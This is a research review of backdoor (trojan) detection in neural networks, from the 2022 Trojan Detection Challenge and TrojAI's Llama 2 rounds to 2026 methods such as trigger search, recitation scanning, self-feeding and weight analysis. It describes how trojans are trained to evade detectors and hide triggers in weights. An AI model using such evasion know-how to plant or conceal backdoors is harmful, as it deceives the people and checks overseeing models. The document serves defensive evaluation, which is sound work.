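In the evasive track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants made trojans much harder for three baseline detectors to find. Mazeika and colleagues report AUCs, where lower means better hidden, of 0.941 for ordinary trojans and 0.739 for the organizers' own evasive ones, while the winning entries scored close to 0.5. The final round used new networks made with one of the winning methods. On these, the best of three standard detectors reached an AUC of only 0.603, but two teams scored 1.00.

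The organizers conclude that evading existing detectors is not a strong assurance of evading all possible ones. The final round supports this, since the entrants' detectors fully identified networks that the standard detectors almost entirely missed. A paper claiming a stealthy attack therefore shows very little if it tests only published detectors. An attacker would also need to know what detectors a defender might invent after seeing the attack.

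The baseline results show that a detector can fail even when it is trained on examples of the attack. MNTD classifies networks by their outputs on a learned set of inputs. The server retrained it on each entrant's own trojaned networks, but it still did no better than chance on the winning entries. Mazeika and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had completely fooled MNTD under those conditions before. However, a classifier that used the networks' parameters scored 1.00 in the final round, so the trojans were detectable from the weights.

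The 2022 results do not show whether a defender without examples could have found these trojans. Entrants received no new training data for the final round, but they had labelled digit networks from the first stage and could compare the final-round networks with each other, advantages that a buyer with one suspicious network lacks.

Among the published results, two of the organizers' baselines come closest to that buyer's situation. Neural Cleanse and ABS search for triggers in one network at a time and need no labelled networks for training, although they benefit from tuning. In the final round, Neural Cleanse scored 0.603 and ABS scored 0.490. A better single-network method may exist, but entrants had no reason to build one, because a classifier trained on many networks could score perfectly.

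The challenge also favoured the defenders because they worked on trojans that were already finished. In practice an attacker can wait until a detector is public, train a trojan to evade it, and upload the model. Defenders can respond only after they find an example or learn how the attack works. Publishing an attack helps them a great deal because they can then make as many examples as they like. Buyers are exposed until defenders respond.

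The organizers suspect that trojans are hard to plant without leaving detectable traces in the weights, which would give defenders a lasting advantage. The final round is weak evidence for this, because it tested one evasion method on small digit classifiers, and the evasive track had not rewarded attackers for evading parameter classifiers. A stronger test would add the winning parameter classifiers to the server's baselines and run the evasive track again.

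Reese and colleagues say that most teams in the TrojAI program adapted their detection methods to work with few or no trojaned examples. They add that detecting trojans without reference models is very hard in theory, especially when the attacker uses a cryptographically secure trojan, which is built so that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. Both can be true because the teams mostly faced simple attacks, and the program explored advanced ones only to a limited extent.

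### From small models to large language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis". They argue that the number of possible text inputs, and subtle triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, "make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". They add that model sizes have grown faster than defences and that weight analysis gets worse as models grow. Their evidence comes mainly from two detection rounds on language models, which had opposite results.

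Four teams had perfect scores in the April 2024 round. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes the models as versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Half were fully fine-tuned and half were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The page lists two training models, while the final report gives the number as 12. If there were only two, entrants had almost no labelled examples to learn from, which would make the perfect scores more impressive. But the test set had only 12 models, the trojans used fixed phrases that the models tended to reproduce, and some of the detectors with perfect scores did much worse on weaker trojans.

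For the October 2024 detection round, NIST used models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Reese and colleagues report that the detectors' AUCs were below 0.6 and their cross-entropies above 1.0. If half of the 136 test models had trojans, guessing would give an average AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, so a score just under 0.6 is hard to distinguish from luck. Cross-entropies that high mean the detectors were often confidently wrong.

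The change in the trojans is only one possible explanation for the collapse in scores. TrojAI's organizers had moved away from fixed target texts in 2024, but the models had also been trained differently, and the teams had little time left in the program to adapt. The word "obsolete" is therefore too strong for the evidence from these two rounds. They do show that a perfect score on one set of language models did not predict even a moderate score on the next, although entrants had months in between to improve their methods.

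The program did not test models with more than seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues list these among its gaps, along with reasoning models, speech models and agents, and call their work on sophisticated language-model trojans introductory. Much of the later evidence comes from tests that researchers ran on models they had poisoned themselves.

#### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion did well in TrojAI's image and text rounds, and its most direct counterpart for language models is a gradient search for a prompt that produces the bad behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, gives the defender the weights but not the training data. In its tests, three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found adversarial examples, general-purpose strings that made the model drop its safety training.

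The searches produced the behaviour without identifying its cause, as in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. A successful search is therefore weak evidence of a trojan.

Another approach in *ToxScreen* was far more successful. It ranked candidate strings by how often they triggered the bad behaviour, and this recovered the planted trigger wherever the trojan worked well. However, ranking can find a trigger only if the defender can generate a list of candidates that includes it. This may be feasible for a short word, but a whole sentence requires another source of clues, such as a model's tendency to output text it has memorized.

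#### Waiting for the model to recite it

A 2026 scanner called Trigger in the Haystack lets the suspect model write freely and looks for traces of the trigger in the output, on the assumption that the model memorized the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this assumption on a model whose trojan responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. This trigger combines a topic with a tone, so the model has no fixed phrase to recite.

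The researchers drew 512 short texts from the model, and another language model labeled only one of them as related to the trojan. Even that text may not be due to the trojan, since a clean model might also mention Harry Potter once in 512 texts. The test covers a single trojan, so it doesn't show how often free writing fails for other trojans. But it is direct evidence that recitation, which made TrojAI's April 2024 trojans easy to find, can be almost absent when the trigger is an idea.

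*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a related method called self-feeding, which repeatedly gives a model's output back to it as the next input and checks whether the model drifts into the planted behaviour. The method needs no access to the weights, no clean model for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger. It flagged five of the six open-weight models that the researchers had fine-tuned with trojans of 11 kinds. Asking the same question repeatedly exposed a trojan in only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

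Six models are too few to support a detection rate. Detecting five out of six is compatible with a true rate from 36% to nearly 100%, and the method missed one architecture entirely. All six models had trojans, so the test did not measure how often self-feeding would flag a clean one. The researchers have not yet tested context-dependent triggers, which Reese and colleagues consider a major obstacle for language-model detectors.

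#### Reading the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, makes the best case that weight analysis still works on language models. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model or needing a collection of labelled models. Khilar fixed the rule before the test triggers were designed, so it could not have been tuned to them. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojans.

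This result is promising for a defender without examples. With 14 successes out of 14, the true success rate is probably at least 80% for trojans of the same kind. But the test used two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. SmolLM2-360M has 360 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as TrojAI's language models, so the result does not test the claim that weight analysis becomes less effective as models grow. The method also looks for trigger words, and a trojan triggered by a topic or tone may have none that stand out.

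Khilar also trained eight models with a penalty meant to hide the trigger from the statistic, and the original rule then failed. The method scores each token at several places in the network and keeps the highest score. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place, but another token now had a higher score elsewhere. A defender who knew which place to check could have found the trigger, but the paper gives no rule for choosing that place that holds up against this attack.
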